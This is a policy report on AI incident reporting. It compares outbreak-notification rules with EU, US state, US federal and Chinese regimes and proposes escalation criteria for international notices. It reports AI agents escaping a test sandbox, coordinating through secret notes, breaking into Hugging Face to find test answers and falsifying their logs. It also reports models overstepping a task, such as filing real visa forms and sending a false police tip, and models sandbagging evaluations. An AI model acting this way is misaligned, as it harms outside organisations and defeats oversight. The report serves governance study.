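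AI developers also have unusually detailed records. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and had an AI model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other cases as severe. Epidemiologists cannot rerun an outbreak, but Anthropic's researchers restarted models from chosen points in the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw to test whether they would behave differently.

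These records can still mislead. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case. Forlini reports that two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, found that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack had modified transcripts of their earlier activities. Investigators therefore need to secure original logs that the AI system cannot edit, but there may be no logs for open-weight models running on private machines.

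The greatest advantage over outbreak control is that a company can switch off a hosted model, one that customers reach through the company's servers, within hours. Health officials have never been able to remove a virus from every country that quickly. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access to both models for all users. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Fable returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

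Switching off a model that is resisting control would be harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off. The June case involved a cooperative company and its own government, so it is weak evidence about stopping a system that has already copied itself elsewhere.

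### Which links carry over

| Link | Fit with the health model | What AI would require |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Needs redesign | Reports from developers, companies that deploy models, and victims, with outside checks on monitoring |
| Assess | Transfers in part | Questions that officials can answer while AI's role is still uncertain |
| Notify | Transfers well | Contacts available at all hours, and early notices that may be incomplete |
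| Verify | Needs redesign | Access to original logs and, where possible, to the model itself |
| Warn others | Transfers with one change | More secrecy about flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Respond | Depends on who holds the weights | A tested way to switch off hosted models, and protection for likely targets if copies are loose |

Warnings about AI incidents need more secrecy than warnings about outbreaks because publishing a software flaw can help attackers, as the Firefox result suggests, while publishing a disease's symptoms does not help it spread. The health rules already allow WHO to inform governments in confidence, so this would mostly mean using an existing mechanism more often.

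The disease-outbreak model fits best while the developer still controls the only copies of an AI system's weights. A notice sent at that stage can lead to a worldwide shutdown, an option that doesn't exist for a disease. Once the weights are public or stolen, nothing equivalent to quarantine is possible, and a notice mainly gives other countries time to protect themselves.

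## Which AI incidents must be reported today, and to whom?

As of December 2026, the European Union and California require companies that develop the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027. Most of these duties apply only after a death, an injury or very large damage. In 2026, AI agents broke into several outside organisations without causing such harm, and the companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

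### What counts as serious in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and the European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on that duty.

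The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Many companies have complained that the Act leaves these terms vague. It doesn't explain, for instance, when harm to property becomes "serious".

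The practical details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that hasn't signed it must show compliance another way, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

The Code gives a company two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, perhaps because an attack may still be spreading. The five-day limit also applies if someone takes a model's weights out of secure storage, or if the model does so itself.

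The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. As under the health rules, the first report may be incomplete. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report on the root causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. A near miss on its own requires no report. The company has to mention near misses only if its monitoring finds a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident.

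The Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. Officials must keep trade secrets and other sensitive details confidential. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

### California's law and its copies

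California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the National Law Review, the term covers unauthorised access to model weights or a loss of control, if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would therefore not require a report if a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, whereas the EU's Code would require one within five days.

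The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to Counsel Stack's text of the statute. Members of the public can report incidents through the same online portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers must separately send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

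Nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. The state may share them with legislators, but CalMatters (2025) warns that those copies may leave out whatever companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary that does not name companies.

New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

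| | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption or a breach of fundamental rights rules | Death, injury or catastrophe, and some deception by a model | Essentially the same as California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
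| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and its fine applies to large developers, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. That $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so only the EU's penalty is likely to matter financially.

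### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first serious test of these laws. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

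According to METR's investigation, as reported by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes, and 700 of them joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What became known | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Days later | The attacker was a group of OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
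| 10 August | California considered the breach too minor for SB 53 | A state official, at a hearing |
| Late August | How the agents had coordinated and faked parts of their logs | METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had let in |
| Mid-October | The AI Office wanted more information from OpenAI | The European Commission |

The public did not learn any of this from a mandatory report. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little about what OpenAI's managers knew.

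### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His office later added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, and nobody has put the damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the remaining category is deception. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it, although KQED and Mission Local both describe the exclusion as covering what happens during safety evaluations in general. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, and the agents faked parts of their own logs, so someone could argue that this category applied. But the deception would also have had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the officials' reading is probably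 the more natural one.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have exposed weak safeguards before the test.

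In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). A state can therefore pursue a company over an incident that its reporting law doesn't cover, but only if it learns of the incident some other way.

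### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, most likely because it has signed the Code, which expressly includes cyberattacks. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidance on the Act does include them, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required the report. Fischer and Presta think its definition arguably leaves out an attack that caused no death, infrastructure failure, rights violation or serious harm to property. The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research, which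 would also exempt a company's internal tests. If they are right, the duty to report would not cover a new model during the months when only its developer knows what it can do.

In October the Commission said the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the limits of the EU's rules. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The EU's system at least allowed a regulator to ask further questions.

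In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. For now, a company can therefore reasonably report one breach and not another.

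### Incidents that came out late

KQED warned in July that silence from other developers didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta and Google have since acknowledged that their models broke into outside organisations, and Anthropic has disclosed similar break-ins. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. Most didn't expose personal data, so data breach laws mostly didn't apply either.

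When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and disclosed it only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the break-in, by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

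In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic found it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reporting deadline would have saved days at most. In the Australian case the company already knew about the breach, and a 72-hour rule that covered it would have saved nearly four weeks.

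### What Washington asks for

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI system has broken out of a test. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They committed to four layers of controls and audits, but the accord is voluntary.

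Anthropic's October disclosures covered the police tip and another incident, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the disclosures with a firmer demand that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm.

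This reporting requirement has no clear legal force. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Until that process exists, companies that want to comply have no settled rules on what triggers a report or what form it should take.

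The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency, CISA (which leads civilian cyberdefence) and NIST (which develops technical standards). They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but generally not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because then the agent was not the primary cause.

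This definition fits the events of 2026 much better than the state laws do. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably qualify, as would the visa applications. The practices also define near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and set up channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the practices, companies should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart a system. Hoefer points out that a candid report would be very useful to anyone suing the company, which is a reason to expect companies to report cautiously.

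California could make federal practices of this kind partly binding. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to report under the federal standard would then violate SB 53 if it failed to meet that standard.

### China's emergency plans

China's emergency system already covers AI, but its rules are less specific about catastrophic risks from frontier models. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks.

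In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued more detailed guidelines. They sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover model tampering and cyberattacks that use AI, among other things, and recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's general emergency law: preparing, monitoring, responding and recovering.

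China's binding rules from 2023 require companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before release. An October 2025 update to the country's Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring AI risks. Zhang and colleagues write that Chinese regulations require incident reporting but mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to the safety measures they will take if a model becomes dangerous.

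Chinese officials would probably have less trouble than American officials deciding who should run the response to an AI emergency, since they could use a structure that already handles floods and epidemics. It is less clear that they would hear about a dangerous test inside a company.

### Proposals to close the gaps

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper from the research group GovAI, uses the Hugging Face breach to identify flaws in American and European reporting rules. It concludes that the rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. Even in the EU, where OpenAI did report, the rules do not require an outside investigation.

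GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This is probably its most important proposal, because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. It would also lead to many more reports, so California's emergency office would need staff who could tell a strange test result from a dangerous one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, likewise lists how to sort incident information among the choices California now has to make.

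GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. Such tracing could have helped Hugging Face when it did not know whose models were attacking it. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Under its recommendations, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and authorities would check that they had done so and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry.

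An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), gives the government a larger role during an incident. It is based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. The case might claim that the system cannot help someone without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would be an incident, even if it hurt no one.

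The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency effort to contain the incident, and would then investigate with extensive access to the system. It could also require every relevant developer to strengthen its security.

Ortega's definition does not require waiting for deaths, but it depends on the case the company wrote beforehand. A vague case makes few claims that an event could weaken. The proposal also covers only publicly available systems, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes, however, that companies could write such cases for internal use too.

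### Who has to warn another country?

None of these laws requires a government to warn a country outside the EU. SB 53 allows but does not require California to share reports with its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the US federal government, and it does not mention foreign governments. The federal practices of October are voluntary and direct information to American agencies. The Chinese rules that Zhang and colleagues describe concern companies and authorities within China.

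The EU comes closest to international reporting, because companies report to a body that serves 27 countries. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality agreements, but it doesn't require them to, even when the danger is urgent.

If the US government had known about the Medicare breach during the month before OpenAI sent its email, none of these laws would have required it to tell Australia.

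## Which AI events should trigger an international notice?

Three kinds of event should trigger an international notice before anyone has confirmed harm: the theft of a dangerous model's weights, expert-level AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, and an AI system that nobody can stop. Most other events need to be judged case by case, and a rule broad enough to catch nearly all the serious ones will also produce many false alarms.

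*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure for making that judgement. The procedure is meant to bring governments together only when one country's response would not be enough. That could be because several countries have suffered harm, because containing the event requires action abroad, or because permanent damage in one country affects others.

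### Eight questions and three outcomes

An assessor works through eight questions in order and stops as soon as one determines the outcome. "Escalate" means a joint international response is needed, "alert" means sending information or offering help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the event? | Continue | Discard |
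| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Is it one of three events on an immediate-escalation list? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Does it share a cause with other recent events? | Assess them together | Assess it alone |
| 5 | Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Do other countries need to help contain it or respond to its spread? | Escalate | Continue |
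| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Was it a serious near miss that could recur in other developers' systems or other countries? | Alert | Discard |

The sixth question can also lead to an alert if the harm is spreading abroad but is reversible and can be contained at home. For the fifth question, the assessor rates harm on a five-level scale, and levels 4 and 5 lead to escalation. The thresholds are adjustable, so governments that disagree about how much risk to accept could still follow the same steps.

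An assessor who has little confidence in the answer to the first question keeps the case open while others look for evidence.

### An always-notify list for AI

The third question follows the always-notify list in the health rules, under which a single case of smallpox is enough. Three AI events would count:

- an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
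- someone has taken the weights of a model that would make serious misuse significantly easier, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its AI system

In each case there may be little time to act, the harm could be severe and permanent, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage.

A list is also easier to pass down to the people who have to use it. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* describes a 2009 survey of American state epidemiologists. More than 90% of their jurisdictions required reports of suspected cases of the four always-notify diseases within 24 hours of diagnosis, but only about a quarter used WHO's decision instrument to assess other events. The survey covers written rules in one rich country, so it doesn't show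 how many cases doctors actually reported.

The third item on the AI list should cover only systems that are acting against instructions and that neither the developer nor the operator can stop. A developer that has published a model's weights can never shut down every copy, so if the current wording is read literally, any incident involving an open-weight model would go straight to escalation.

The list will also need revising as AI changes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a loop in which agreed red lines define what is unacceptable and incident records provide evidence for refining and enforcing those red lines.

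### Adding small events together

The fourth question borrows from DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). Under them, a firm must treat several small incidents as one major incident if they meet all three of these conditions:

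- they happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the test for a major incident

Suppose a bank with two million customers has three payment failures in four months, all caused by the same faulty software. Each lasts 50 minutes and affects a different 40,000 customers. None is major by itself, but together they affect 120,000 customers and last two and a half hours. The bank would have to report them because these totals exceed the limits of 100,000 customers and two hours of downtime. Firms must check for such patterns every month. The European Union's cybersecurity law has a nearly identical grouping rule (European Union, 2024).

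For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose shorter periods. Incidents would count together if they occurred within about 30 days and involved the same model, dataset or other technical component. The period would be 60 days for incidents involving similar uses or affected groups, and 90 days for incidents in which unrelated models showed the same behaviour.

These periods are probably too short. A bank can see all of its own failures, whereas investigators may need months to connect incidents at different AI companies. In one test case involving Russian military intelligence, they made the connection months or years later. The procedure has no way to reopen an expired period. Still, Gomez and Machado make a fair point in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that even imperfect groupings would give governments something to test and improve.

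### The test on ten incidents

The team tried the procedure on ten documented incidents, then changed some of the facts to see whether the outcome would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
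| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of real people, including children | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 countries |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence ran an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Severe harm from linked incidents |
| A network linked to the same agency planted false articles for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm from linked incidents |
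| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly defamed a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe on a larger scale |
| Police in India stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No evidence that AI was involved |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
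| OpenAI did not alert police to violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

The researchers designed the procedure, chose the cases and judged the results themselves, with no independent set of right answers. The test therefore shows that people can follow the steps, but not how often the procedure would miss a serious event or raise a false alarm. The cases also overlap, because the planted articles were part of the Russian influence campaign.

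None of the ten original incidents met any of the three conditions for immediate escalation. One met a condition only when it was altered so that AI had helped to produce the ricin. Immediate escalation, the part of the procedure that matters most for catastrophic risk, is therefore the least tested.

The team also applied its own rules unevenly. The written procedure excludes no field of use, but the researchers discarded the military case as out of scope and suggested referring such cases elsewhere. They thought it would have been the most severe case in the set. In the defamation case, they assumed the developer could still intervene, even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. Officials working under time pressure would probably be less consistent. A better test would give the same incidents to several independent teams and compare their answers.

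The attack on Hugging Face came three months after the paper. OpenAI did not notice the models' attack for about a week, so an assessor would first have to decide whether the company had a confirmed ability to stop them. If it did, the case would probably end in an alert, because the known damage was limited but the same failure could happen elsewhere. An alert would have been worthwhile, since Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar break-ins.

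The sixth question leads to escalation if harm has occurred in two or more countries, or is still spreading and needs action abroad. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal meets neither condition, because an American company's agent attacked one Australian system and the attack is over. Australia might therefore receive an alert, or nothing at all, about an attack on its own government. A simple extra rule would fix this: if an AI system developed or run in one country causes harm in another, the first country tells the second.

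### Four ways to miss a serious incident

Waiting for confirmed harm is the most dangerous of the four causes the paper identifies. If the rule requires proof of injury, a developer that knows about a theft but cannot see what the thief does next does not have to report it.

Judging events one at a time misses harm that builds up across them. At the peak of the Grok case, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The researchers thought a single image might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-level scale. They rate the combined harm inconsistently, at level 4 or 5 in one passage and level 3 in another, where only the spread across borders leads to escalation. For catastrophic risk, the equivalent would be a series of harmless escapes from test environments that could each look like one company's mistake but together would suggest that safeguards were failing across the industry.

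A threshold is also of little use if nobody can tell when it has been crossed. One category in the EU's AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer can hardly check during an emergency. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to translate such phrases into measurable signs before an incident occurs.

Evidence from health supports them. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) had an investigator apply the four questions in the health rules to 175 past disease events, using only what was known at the time. Three experts then judged the same events with hindsight. The investigator's answers matched the experts' for 96% of events on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether the event was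 unusual and 50% on whether it was serious.

The fourth cause is treating a continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no clear beginning or end and constantly crosses borders. Escalating it permanently would give governments no new information, but ignoring it could hide a sudden deterioration. The proposed solution is borrowed from bank fraud monitoring, in which the firm sets a normal level and reports an abnormal rise. The same method could work for attempts to get weapons advice from a chatbot, where a sudden jump in refused requests would be worth reporting but a steady number would not.

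### Notices before any incident

Governments could also notify one another of theft, dangerous capabilities or very large training runs before any AI system has caused harm. The case for notification is stronger for some of these triggers than for others.

Theft of model weights is the strongest case for an international notice. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the developer may be the only one who knows about the theft. A warning could help other governments protect likely targets. European finance rules similarly treat any malicious break-in to systems that support a firm's critical functions as a major incident, even if nobody yet knows the consequences.

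One serious objection is that the thief may work for a government that would receive the notice, and even a careful notice could reveal what investigators know. The coordination body would therefore need to be able to limit who receives the details, at least at first.

A second difficulty is deciding which thefts matter. Stealing a model that is little better than free ones changes very little. Gomez and colleagues therefore limit the trigger to models that would significantly boost misuse, but somebody has to decide which models those are. Developers and regulators should classify each model before a theft, because arguing about it afterwards would delay the notice.

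The case for reporting a dangerous capability is that governments could use the warning to patch software or tighten controls on laboratory materials before open-weight models gain the same capability. Those models usually take a few months to catch up with the best closed ones. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests agreeing in advance on red lines that would trigger set procedures, such as threat reporting if AI helps to design biological weapons. It argues that these tools should be ready whether or not governments agree on a comprehensive treaty.

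Unlike a theft, a capability can go unnoticed unless the developer tests for it. A company that must report every alarming result has a reason to test less, so a duty to report would need to be paired with a duty to test. Results can also mislead, because some models deliberately perform badly during evaluations. A trigger as loose as "cannot rule out helping novices" might apply to nearly every new frontier model, and several developers' models would have met it in 2025. It would be more informative to report the first model that reaches a defined level on an agreed test, while keeping the method confidential.

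Notices of very large training runs are easier to define. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. A company can estimate the number of operations before training begins. The EU's Seveso III directive similarly imposes safety duties before anything goes wrong, once a chemical site handles more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance.

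The size of a training run is a weak guide to danger, as the worm built with smaller models showed. A rival government would also learn from a notice when to expect a new model and roughly how large it will be, while most recipients would have no action to take. Training runs are therefore better reported in regular declarations, like the yearly plans that members of the chemical weapons treaty file, than in urgent notices. These declarations could help a coordination body work out which companies it should expect to hear from.

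### Four real alerts and fifty false ones

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when the events it is looking for are rare. Suppose officials assess 1,000 AI events a year, and five of them really need international action. A rule catches 80% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995. It would give:

- real alerts: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- false alerts: 0.05 × 995 = 49.75, or about 50
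- share of alerts that are real: 4 ÷ (4 + 49.75) = about 7%

Officials would therefore investigate 13 or 14 alerts for each real one and still miss one serious event a year. They could make the rule stricter or looser. The accuracy figures in the other two rows below are also invented.

| Rule | Real events caught | Real events missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
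| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 3 | 2 | About 10 | 23% |
| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 4 | 1 | About 50 | 7% |
| Loose: catches 100%, wrongly flags 20% | 5 | 0 | 199 | 2% |

Each year, the loose rule catches one more serious event than the middle rule and raises about 150 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if officials respond to each alarm by sending a confidential message and asking a few companies to check their logs, because the extra event could be a catastrophe. But if each alarm shuts down a model that millions of people use, the false alarms would be far too disruptive, and governments would soon stop believing the alarms.

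The health rules strongly favour catching every important event. Baker and Fidler read them as implying a standard of 100% for events that meet the notification test. In the study by Edelstein and colleagues, the test caught 44 of the 46 events that the experts considered internationally important, but it also flagged 80 of the 129 that they did not, so just over a third of the events it flagged were ones the experts considered important.

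A notice system for AI events with the same error rates could do much worse, because serious events made up about a quarter of the disease sample but only 0.5% of the 1,000 invented AI events. It would catch nearly all five serious events but raise more than 600 false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues thought the low accuracy was acceptable as long as governments filed few notices. They also point out that, in practice, officials would screen out the least worrying events before applying the test, which would improve the results.

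### Why alerts should come in grades

A low-effort first alert should be followed by a closer check, because most first alerts would be false. Over ten years, the middle rule would produce about 40 real alerts and 500 false ones. If a second team confirmed 90% of the real alerts and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones, 36 real and 50 false alerts would remain. The real share would rise from 7% to about 42%, which is high enough to justify calling governments together.

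The second check wrongly dismisses four real events over the decade, and it can't recover the ten that the first rule never flagged. The first rule should therefore be loose, and those who receive an early alert should keep taking simple precautions until someone has a good reason to cancel it.

WHO already filters outbreak information in stages, and very little of it reaches the public as an alarm. According to slides from WHO (2018), its systems detect 500,000 pieces of information in a typical month. Staff and software reduce these to 5,000 signals, investigate 300 events and complete ten formal risk assessments. WHO's *Rapidly detecting and responding to health emergencies* gives a figure of 7,000 signals a month.

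The formal alarm has fewer levels. According to *To tier or not to tier*, governments negotiating the 2024 amendments considered a traffic-light system and then an "early action alert" below the full emergency, but adopted neither. *From PHEIC to PHECs* proposes lower-level alerts for Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, that would release some money and technical help before a full declaration. That support might give governments a reason to report.

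Grading emergencies doesn't suit every system. In 2018, the main international humanitarian agencies replaced their three levels of emergency with a single decision on whether to scale up. Officials can also use a middle level to put off deciding a difficult case. Each grade of AI alert should therefore require specific actions, and each alert should have a date by which officials must raise, renew or cancel it.

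In the procedure by Gomez and colleagues, an assessor normally reaches the alert level only after deciding that the event doesn't need escalation. It would be safer to send a confidential alert as soon as a case looks plausible and decide about escalation afterwards. The three always-notify events would still go straight to escalation, which is a good reason to keep that list short and its wording precise.

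## What international AI bodies have been proposed?

The main proposals for an international AI body range from a shared registry of emergency plans to an organisation that could halt AI development worldwide. Nobody has tried any of them on AI, so the case for each is based on argument and on how similar bodies work in other fields. Urgent notices between governments, the core of the health rules, play only a small part in most of these designs. The designs that give the body the most authority focus on what a company must show before it builds or releases a model.

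### Emergency plans and ready-made treaties

Mengesha's registry of crisis plans would need the least authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write crisis scenarios. One might involve a model that copies itself out of a company's servers but then fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how dangerous it is. Each participating company or government agency would file a dated plan in a standard format, stating its threshold for acting, what it would do and the resources it had set aside. The scenarios might be public, but only the participants and the authority running the registry would see the plans.

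If model weights were stolen, for example, the developer might expect cloud companies to shut down any machine running the stolen copy within an hour, while the largest cloud company planned to wait for a court order. Neither plan is unreasonable, and the registry would reveal the conflict in time to settle it.

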